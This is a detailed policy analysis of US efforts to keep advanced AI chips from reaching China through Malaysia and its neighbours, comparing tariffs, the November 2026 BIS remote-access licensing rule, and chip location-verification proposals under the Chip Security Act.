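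Johari now relies on the agreement he had called void. "You promised us a 19% tariff rate," he told the Americans, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027*. He wants the total of all the new tariffs to stay below that ceiling. For now Malaysia faces only the 10% tariff from July, and it expects a final decision on the rest in early 2027.

### Can the new tariffs punish weak chip controls?

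Section 301 expressly authorises tariffs, as Sheppard's *Capacity For More Tariffs?* (2026) notes, so the threat is on firmer legal ground than before. But the process is slower, and the tariffs must respond to the practices under investigation. USTR (2026) opened the investigations on 11 March, and the hearing on its proposals comes more than ten months later. USTR had to decide whether a country's practices were unreasonable or discriminatory and whether they burdened American commerce. Steptoe's list of the practices USTR objected to includes subsidised lending and weak labour protections, but not lax export controls.

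USTR might still count them indirectly, because Malaysia's "existing commitments" include Article 5.2. An importer charged the extra seven percentage points could then argue in court that chips reaching China have nothing to do with surplus factory capacity.

The same tariff also has to enforce many other promises. Malaysia's agreement covers digital taxes, cheese names, nuclear fuel and about $70 billion of investment in the United States. A government that delivered the investment but did little to police chip exports might reasonably expect to keep its lower tariff rate.

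A tariff under Section 232 would be a more natural threat, since Section 232 is meant to protect national security and the ruling left it intact. Semiconductors made up 28% of Malaysia's exports to the United States in 2024, and the Malaysian guide listed a future chip tariff among the risks of not signing. If the administration imposes the broad semiconductor tariff, it could offer a lower rate to countries that police AI chip exports, much as it has offered Taiwan relief in return for investment. It has not announced such an offer.

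### Licences for countries that had promised to help

The licensing rule released on 16 November covers five countries that BIS considers an elevated diversion risk. The table lists their trade agreements, as recorded in March by Opportimes' *The 8 Trade Reconciliation Agreements (ART) signed by the United States* (2026), and the tariffs proposed nine days after the rule's release.

| Country | Reciprocal trade agreement | Proposed tariff | Possible change |
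|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Signed October 2025, not ratified | 18% | Up to 25% |
| Indonesia | Signed February 2026 | 18% | Up to 25% |
| Thailand | Framework only | 18% | Up to 25% |
| Singapore | None | 20% | Down to 10% with an agreement |
| Brazil | None | Outside this investigation | |

BIS imposed the same licence requirement on Malaysia and Indonesia as on Singapore and Brazil, which had signed no agreement to align. It could have spared Malaysia and Indonesia if their promises had persuaded it that they were keeping chips from leaking to China. BIS evidently didn't think those promises, or Malaysia's sixteen-month-old permit rule, made licences unnecessary.

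This counts against the tariff strategy, but not decisively. Malaysia's agreement never took effect, so the rule doesn't show what would have happened if Malaysia had carried out the agreement. BIS also had to judge the risk partly from shipments made before either country signed. Smugglers prefer busy trading hubs, so even a diligent government might not reduce the risk enough.

The argument that bargaining needs time is fair for Indonesia, which had signed only nine months earlier, but less convincing for Malaysia, which has had a law on strategic goods since 2010. Adding AI chips to the control list, or prosecuting someone for moving them illegally, would be better evidence of progress than another clause in a trade agreement.

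A stronger reply is that bargaining and licences can work together. With so few officers abroad, BIS needs local help to find out whether licensed buyers keep their chips. According to the National Law Review (2026), when BIS reviews licence applications, it will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement. Malaysia could therefore get easier access to chips by policing them better.

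Faster licence approval is a better incentive than a tariff on furniture. It matters most to the companies that import AI chips, and BIS, which grants the licences, also looks for diverted chips. BIS can adjust the reward one application at a time, while a tariff increase would punish thousands of exporters who have never handled a chip. The reward would work without any tariff, provided that BIS actually approves licences faster for countries that help.

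## Can a tariff reach chips abroad that are rented over a network?

When a Chinese company rents AI chips in Malaysia, it owes no American tariff, because nothing enters the United States. No hardware enters China either, and until November 2026 American export controls did not clearly cover such rentals. A new BIS rule requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule can reach chips that a tariff can't, but it depends on sellers finding out who a data centre's customers are.

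### Renting instead of importing

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to train a model on chips it is not allowed to buy. It opens an account with a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, uploads its code and training data, and pays by the hour. The chips do the calculations in Johor, and the finished model comes back over the network as a file. The servers may have arrived from Taiwan two years earlier, before the data centre had any Chinese customers.

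American law long treated buying and renting differently. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that a company based in China needs a licence to obtain advanced chips anywhere outside the United States, even through a foreign subsidiary. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that renting out computing capacity was a service outside its rules, since the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS told suppliers in May 2025 to treat AI training for Chinese companies as a warning sign of weapons or military intelligence work. It did not ban rentals in general.

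Chinese companies have turned to renting AI chips. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* cites a Financial Times report that iFlytek, a speech-recognition company barred from buying Nvidia's A100 chips, could rent them through third parties. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a data centre in Jakarta.

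There is no reliable total for the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, and attributes much of this to data centres built to serve China. But import figures don't distinguish the chips that Chinese companies rented from those that served other customers or that smugglers shipped onward.

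### Could a government tax the data instead?

Only data and payments cross a border during a rental. The American tariff schedule expressly excludes telecommunications transmissions from the goods it covers. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that digital files sent to Texas from Pakistan were not "articles" under another trade law. Section 232 uses the same word, so a court might well read it the same way. Even a new American duty on data would not reach these rentals, because the data travels between Malaysia and China.

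Malaysia or China could in theory charge its own duty on electronic transmissions. Members of the World Trade Organization first agreed not to charge such duties in 1998 and have repeatedly extended this moratorium, but their 2024 decision set it to expire by 31 March 2026. Whether it is still in force matters little for rented chips, because a customs office would have to decide what a file is worth, and the weights of a trained model could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars or nothing. Members also disagree about whether cloud computing is a transmission or a service.

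The United States has itself opposed this kind of duty. In a July 2025 joint statement with the United States, Indonesia promised to remove its tariff lines for digital products, which had a rate of zero, and to support a permanent moratorium on such duties.

### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that gives covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, the legal measure of computing power. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

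Most of the rule's other provisions try to prevent easy ways around that threshold:

- **Linked data centres.** The limit applies to the combined capacity of sites that share work over a network, so an operator can't escape it by dividing its chips between two buildings.
- **Later changes of use.** If a data centre starts renting to covered companies after its chips arrive and goes over the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence.
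- **Customer checks.** A seller has to obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls them.
- **Existing services.** Data centres that were already renting out this much computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue.

Suppose a Malaysian data centre bought 1,000 H200s in 2024 to serve local banks. If the banks leave in 2027 and the owner rents 800 of the chips to a company in Shanghai, the owner needs a licence, even though no chip has moved and the original seller may not know about the rental.

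The 90-day deadline could be hard to meet, because federal rules generally give agencies up to 90 days to decide a licence application. Operators who miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They could probably keep running the chips they have but might struggle to buy more.

Computing power that a data centre provides only for "commercial recommender systems" is exempt if the exporter reports it to BIS. These systems rank or suggest products, videos and other content, but must not generate content themselves. The exemption would let a Chinese retailer rent chips to recommend shoes. But the same chips could train a language model at night, and a seller would find that hard to detect.

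### Licences and reports for five countries

The separate licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil applies regardless of who will rent the chips, and it also covers transfers within each country. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions between approved companies.

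The exception for American companies and their subsidiaries applies only if the supplier reports each month's transactions to BIS by the first business day of the next month. According to the National Law Review, each report has to give:

- the parties and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product name, its export-control classification and its TPP
- the quantity and the date

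These reports are much more useful than American customs entries for identifying chips, because they name the product. But the list does not include serial numbers, so BIS could not use a report alone to identify the buyer of a particular chip found in China.

An American cloud company can therefore bring 10,000 Blackwell chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one if the data centre will give Chinese companies access above the 12,000,000 TPP limit. WilmerHale points out that this part of the rule has no exception for American operators.

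### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

The National Law Review converts the limit into hardware, using approximate figures for the newer chips:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit | Equivalent in servers or racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 eight-chip servers |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 | 5 racks of 72 chips |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 223 | 4 racks of 72 chips |
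| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 72 eight-chip servers |

At Nvidia's price for Chinese customers of about $27,000 each, 758 H200s would cost roughly $20 million. They would draw about one megawatt, a tenth of the size at which BIS told exporters in 2025 to look more closely at a data centre. The INF Tech arrangement in Jakarta would be about seven times the limit.

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now formally rescinded, would have let a customer buy more than twice that amount each year without a licence.

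But a company just under the limit, with 758 H200s, could still train a capable model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, whose processors are about as fast as the H200's. At that rate, 758 H200s would need about five months. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, and the best models of 2026 need far more computing power, so the company would fall well short of the frontier.

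The limit seems inconsistent with the licences for direct sales. If the 150,000 chips that BIS approved for Tencent were all H200s, they would have almost 200 times as much computing power as a data centre in Malaysia can rent to Tencent without a licence. BIS could also approve rentals above the limit, since it reviews these applications case by case, and it may prefer to know about large rentals even if it allows them.

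### What does a seller have to know?

The licence requirement depends on the seller's knowledge, which under export law includes awareness of a high probability that the use is forbidden. A server manufacturer therefore can't avoid the requirement by not asking. If a data centre won't or can't provide enough information about its customers, and the seller can't resolve the doubt before shipping, the rule presumes that the seller knows the use is forbidden.

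This presumption is the strongest part of the rule. Before it, a seller could reasonably say that it had no need to know who a data centre's customers were. Now the data centre has a reason to answer the seller's questions about them, because it may not get its servers otherwise.

A tenant describes its ownership to the data centre, which describes its checks to the seller, which keeps the records for BIS. Someone who wants to hide a Chinese customer therefore only has to deceive the data centre. A tenant that lies about its ownership is harder to catch than a diverted server, because the servers it uses are where they are supposed to be.

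### Shell customers and split workloads

A Chinese developer could rent through a new company in Singapore with a local director and no obvious Chinese shareholder. The rule covers access "to or for" a covered company, so using an intermediary doesn't remove the need for a licence, and the customer checks must include indirect ownership and control. According to Holland & Knight, the rule can also apply when a customer from another country uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. But control can rest on a private contract or a loan that appears in no public register.

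A company can't avoid the limit by splitting its rentals among ten shell tenants in the same data centre if the operator recognises them, because the limit applies to all covered companies together. Ten unrelated Chinese start-ups renting 80 H200s each would also exceed it.

A better way to avoid the limit is to use unrelated data centres. Ten independent operators could each rent 750 H200s to the same Chinese developer, for a total of 7,500, and each would be below the limit. If the developer connected the sites with its own software, BIS might argue that the sites were linked, but the operators might not know about each other.

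Whether a renter can split work between distant sites depends on the task. Chips training one large model exchange data constantly, which is slow over long distances. Answering users' questions, generating training data and running many small experiments are much easier to divide. The rule therefore makes it harder to rent one large training cluster than to rent the same number of chips in small groups.

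American data centres are another gap. The rule covers chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them, so the National Law Review concludes that it doesn't reach computing power rented from a site in the United States, where the chips never leave the country. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, but it has not become law. The act would give BIS authority over foreign access to controlled chips through cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

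### Did BIS need a new law?

BIS had supported that bill. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed more authority and questions whether the existing statute supports every part of the rule.

BIS's legal position is strongest when it controls a shipment. The Export Control Reform Act lets it refuse chips because of their intended use, and renting them to a Chinese company is a use. Its position is weaker when the chips are already in place and only the company renting them changes, because BIS has to call that a "transfer" although the chips stay with the same owner. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't clearly identify which prohibition makes a licence necessary for existing services.

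BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. Since 2023 its rules have required a licence for chips "for an entity" based in China, and it now says this requirement always applied when a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. It tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable", and BIS's earlier advice about computing services would help a company accused of breaking the law before November.

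Suing BIS would be difficult because the statute exempts the agency's export control decisions from most ordinary court review. A challenger would probably have to show that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

### The cost to lawful business

A company can fall under the rule without being a plausible threat. Volvo Cars is a Swedish manufacturer, but its controlling shareholder, Geely, is based in China. If Volvo rented 400 B200s in Sweden to develop driver-assistance software, the supplier of the chips would need an American licence if it knew about the arrangement when it sold them.

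Small cloud companies may suffer more than large ones. Amazon already has staff who screen customers, while a new operator with 500 chips may have to investigate its tenants' shareholders before a manufacturer will sell it more chips. If licences take months, data centres may find it easier to refuse all Chinese customers, including those BIS would have approved.

The rule also limits how foreign factories may make advanced chips for designers that the US government has not approved, mainly to stop Chinese companies from having their designs made abroad. Holland & Knight warns that designers in Israel can't qualify for one of the two accepted categories and face immediate disruption unless they are already in the other.

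### How have companies and governments responded?

Much of the opposition to controls on cloud computing came before the rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that industry groups and foreign governments were wary of the Remote Access Security Act because it would give Washington broad power over an international service. They can make similar arguments about the rule to BIS, which is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

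The administration was divided as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement between agencies. The disagreement matters for enforcement because BIS will have to decide the licence applications and find the violations.

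Just before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures would help officials find large clusters and notice missing chips, but would not show who was renting the chips.

Beijing has reasons to object to an American rule that restricts Chinese companies in third countries. But it also wants those companies to use Chinese chips, which they are more likely to do if American chips are harder to rent.

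### Tariff or licence?

The four things governments may want to control about AI chips make the difference between the two instruments clearer:

| Object of control | A tariff on chips entering the United States | The November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips are made | Can favour American factories if it covers enough chips | Doesn't favour American factories, but restricts which designers can use foreign ones |
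| Where chips are installed | Can raise the cost of installing them in the United States | Requires licences for five countries, with an exception for American companies |
| Who owns them | Has no effect on resale after import | Lets BIS examine most non-American buyers in those countries |
| Who uses them | Can depend on the use declared at import | Requires a licence when covered companies can use more than 12,000,000 TPP abroad |

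A tariff is better suited to the first of these aims. For the other three, even a 100% tariff would not affect a customer in Shanghai renting chips in Johor, while a licence can depend on who the customer is. The rule's weakness is that BIS can only act on customers it knows about.

The rule does include trade measures as a punishment. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licences or other measures. An import restriction might persuade a government to inspect its data centres, but Washington would first need evidence that the government had known about forbidden rentals and let them continue. Trade statistics would not provide that evidence, because rented chips, unlike smuggled servers, leave no gap in them.

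## What could track a chip after it has crossed the border?

Customs records end at the border, so officials who want to know whether a chip is still in Malaysia need another source. They can inspect the data centre, ask its owner to vouch for the chip, look it up in a registry, or get a signal from the chip itself. These are all forms of location verification, or methods of checking that a chip is where its seller or owner says it is. The United States may soon require one of these methods for every AI chip sent abroad, under a bill called the Chip Security Act.

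### What each method proves

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The chips were in the building on the day of the visit | Where they are a week later |
| Company attestation | A company vouches for the chips | Whether the company is honest and well informed |
| Registry of serial numbers | Where each chip should be, and who should have it | Where it is |
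| Signal from the chip | The chip was within a certain distance of a known server when it replied | Where it is while switched off, and who is using it |

An inspector can compare the serial numbers in the racks with those the company reported. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this as highly effective but too expensive for routine use. However, in the case over $2.5 billion of servers, the defendants allegedly set up non-working replicas with the right labels and serial-number stickers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether the machines work and to check who is showing them round.

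In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of Nvidia chips and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Even an honest count doesn't show where the chips were before or after it.

Inspectors can check a data centre remotely by directing an employee who carries a live video camera through it. This is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake.

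They could also choose serial numbers at random and order the owner to send those chips to the nearest American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald list this as a new idea for export controls. How well it would work depends on how many chips are missing:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of chips missing)^(number of chips requested)

If half the chips had gone to China, five requests would have a 97% chance of including a missing one, but if only 1% had gone, 30 requests would have a 26% chance. The same arithmetic applies to an inspector who checks a random sample of serial numbers, so both methods are much better at finding a large diversion than a small one.

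Avellar and Grunewald argue that returns would be a small burden, because data centres already swap out faulty chips. They cite a study of an American supercomputing centre that replaced about 0.45% of its chips a year. At that rate, a data centre with 2,000 chips would replace nine a year. Five returns on top of those nine seem tolerable, but 30 would be a nuisance.

A company attestation is a signed statement that all the chips are accounted for. It costs very little, and it is reasonable evidence if the company runs and repairs the chips itself and has a lot to lose by lying. For example, an attestation from Microsoft about its own data centre is stronger evidence than one from a reseller founded last year.

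Most of these checks work better with a registry, because an inspector who finds 900 chips needs to know whether there should be 1,000. BIS has the quantities from licence applications and export filings, but these cover past shipments and don't show what a site holds today. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking the location and ownership of randomly sampled chips from manufacture to destruction, but says that chips already in use would be hard to add.

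A registry also can't reveal chips that nobody registered. International nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq in the 1980s, when they concentrated on known facilities and missed a secret weapons programme.

### How a delay limits distance

A signal from the chip can show roughly where it is without a visit. The usual method has three steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
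2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the reply.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows which chip replied.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × time there and back ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum and about 200,000 km per second in ordinary glass fibre. If a signal from the server takes 10 milliseconds to reach the chip and return, it travels for 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is within about 1,500 km of the server, or about 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre all the way.

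Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Johor, just across the strait. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip isn't on the mainland, whatever kind of cable carried the signal.

A slow reply proves much less, because indirect cables, busy networks and the time the chip needs to sign can all add delay. If the chip in Johor took 50 milliseconds to reply, it could be up to 7,500 km from the landmark. A circle of that radius includes all of China, though the chip might still be in Johor. Using several landmarks narrows down the position, because the chip must lie inside every landmark's circle.

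The result is only as reliable as the chip's key, the landmark servers and the network between them, and a capable adversary could try to interfere with any of these. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion and registering each chip at a specific site. The method works only while a chip is running and connected to a network, so it can't track one in a crate or a warehouse.

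### How accurate is it?

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports tests on two Nvidia chips, a V100 from 2017 and a much newer B200. Using 167 landmarks, the researchers placed the V100 within 270 km of its declared site and ruled out all 11 decoys. They located the B200 to within 44 km, largely because the landmarks around it were denser.

An error of 270 km is small enough to distinguish Johor or Bangkok from China, but too large for Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. An error of 44 km would be small enough there. The tests covered only two chips, though, and can't show how the method would perform against a well-funded smuggling network.

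Researchers have also built a rudimentary version for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald think a full system could be ready in about a year. They cite estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The highest figure would buy only about 31 AI servers at $400,000 each.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates the method as highly feasible, but estimates that it will take two to four years. It expresses doubt that the H100's existing protections are secure enough. If they aren't, a trustworthy system might need new chips.

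### What Nvidia already asks of its customers

Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 to help data centres manage their chips. The customer installs a program that reports each chip's condition to an Nvidia cloud service and can estimate the chip's location, partly from network delays. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the tool cannot switch a chip off, and doubts that it would do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it.

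On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They will have to let Nvidia verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS inspects them. Nvidia will also make its own visits after delivery. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia has not said how it will punish customers who refuse.

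The requirement would apply to a company like Megaspeed. A smuggler posing as a bank or university might escape it. And 100,000 chips are a small share of the world's total.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the act in the House in May 2025, with the Illinois Democrat Bill Foster as his main partner. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the act, says Senator Tom Cotton leads the companion bill. The details below come from *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a June proposal that would add the act's full text to the House defence bill. The final version may differ.

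The act would cover AI chips on the export control list and the computers that contain them, if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. It would exclude ordinary processors and network switches. It has no upper performance limit, so it would cover Blackwell chips, which the January tariff does not. The act would also apply to re-exports and to transfers within a foreign country. A server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia would therefore need location verification even though it never entered the United States. Chips inside the United States would not need it.

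The Commerce Department could choose among several mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, or from another organisation that Commerce considers reliable
- timing-based location checks with a trusted landmark
- any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

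Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. A signed statement might be enough for Amazon's data centre in Ireland, while a new cloud company in Malaysia might need timing checks and inspections.

The deadlines run from the day the act becomes law. The table assumes that this happens on 31 December 2026.

| Time allowed | Date | What Commerce must do |
|---|---|---|
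| 210 days | Late July 2027 | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Late September 2027 | Propose regulations |
| One year | End of December 2027 | Issue the final rule and start requiring a mechanism |
| Two years | End of December 2028 | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed |

Commerce would then have up to two more years to require the stronger mechanisms, so they might not arrive until the end of 2030.

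The June text of the act weakened the duty to report missing chips. Under the March text, the final rule had to require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, or whenever there was evidence of tampering. Under the June text, the rule "may include" this duty. In November, Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen of Reuters still described the act as requiring chipmakers to notify the government of suspected diversion. If the June wording survives and Commerce leaves the duty out, a company could lose track of 500 chips without having to report it under this act.

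The act would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Inspections need such a registry.

### How close is it to becoming law?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then tried to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of that bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version a week earlier, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. Leaders of the two chambers have since been negotiating a joint text.

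On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills in the defence bill. Eastland reported for Bloomberg the next day that his was the last approval needed, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the three bills had changed very little. The joint text was not yet public, and both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that Trump needs this one too much to veto it, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*.

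The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan over tighter limits on sales of chipmaking machines to China, and then impose American controls on those countries' companies.

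### Can it be done?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act in March. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia was more confident in private. He said its representatives never put anything in writing, but in technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview and notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster is a sponsor of the act and the only source for what was said in those discussions. But his account is easier to believe because Nvidia made its own tracking tool compulsory for some customers less than three weeks after the interview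 appeared.

The two sides may partly be talking about different things. A system can clearly locate the chips of a customer who cooperates, but it is much less certain to catch a customer who is trying to deceive it, which is the kind the act is meant for. Ansari suggests that a realistic standard is for tampering to leave evidence, not for it to be impossible.

The industry's objection also applies mainly to signals from the chip. Inspections and attestations need no new technology, and Commerce could start with those.

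### Privacy, security and lost sales

Whoever runs a tracking system can see where other people's computers are. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) warn in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that hardware monitoring could also be used to spy on legitimate users. Fleet Intelligence collects far more than location, including how heavily customers use their chips.

A location check needs much less information. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which the chip measures its own distance from the landmark and reports only that it is in a permitted area. The chip doesn't have to identify itself to the landmark. The act doesn't require such a design, but it directs Commerce to prioritize confidentiality when it considers stronger mechanisms, and to take other countries' privacy laws into account.

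Extra software that answers requests from outside could also give hackers a new way in. In response, the sponsors wrote into the act that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a change to the hardware, or anything that would seriously weaken a chip's security. This does not ban such requirements, so a future administration might look elsewhere for authority to impose them.

The risk to sales is greatest in China. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and mentioned American proposals to track chips. Customers elsewhere may dislike tracking too, but few have a good alternative while Nvidia's chips are scarce. They would have more choice if Chinese chips caught up.

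The sponsors argue that tracking could increase exports. According to the original bill, the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025), if Washington could check where chips were, it could loosen its controls and approve larger shipments to partner countries. The June text calls for Commerce to recommend such changes but doesn't guarantee any. It also lets Commerce waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too much, several other conditions are met, and Congress gets 30 days' notice.

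### Is the act too weak?

Some critics think the act requires too little. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the act's inspections are only "periodic", so owners could predict them and move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, wants random or short-notice visits, which nuclear inspectors use alongside scheduled ones. "Periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, so Commerce could order them under the act as written, but it could also accept scheduled annual visits.

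Surprise visits would cost more and need the host country's consent, and BIS has very few officers abroad. Avellar and Grunewald propose letting approved private auditors do much of the inspection work, running cheap timing checks constantly, and sending an inspector only when something looks wrong.

Rehman also criticises the deadlines. The May 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to require a mechanism, and the current one would give it a year. Avellar and Grunewald think a timing system needs about that long, but a year is longer than necessary for attestations or a first round of inspections.

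### What happens when a chip goes missing?

Tracking can show that a chip has moved but can't recover it. If a server stops replying in Johor and turns up in Shenzhen, BIS can deny the buyer more chips and prosecutors can bring charges, but the server keeps running. An early warning would still have been useful in the $2.5 billion case, in which a large batch of servers allegedly went to China within a few weeks.

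Most missing signals will have innocent causes. At the replacement rate in the supercomputing study, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose about 450 a year to ordinary faults, and more would stop sending signals during repairs or network failures. Unless someone investigates these cases, a smuggler can pass off a smuggled chip as a broken one.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, which is what matters if the chip may lawfully be in China. If Tencent passed some of its licensed H200s to a military laboratory in the same city, a system accurate to 44 km would not detect the transfer.

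Older chips are harder to identify reliably. Fleet Intelligence works on Hopper chips such as the H200, but it can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The V100 test instead recognised a chip from tiny differences in its internal timing, but someone has to record that pattern while a trusted owner still has the chip. Tracking also comes too late for chips already smuggled into China, because their holders have no reason to install tracking software and American inspectors would need the Chinese government's permission to look for them.
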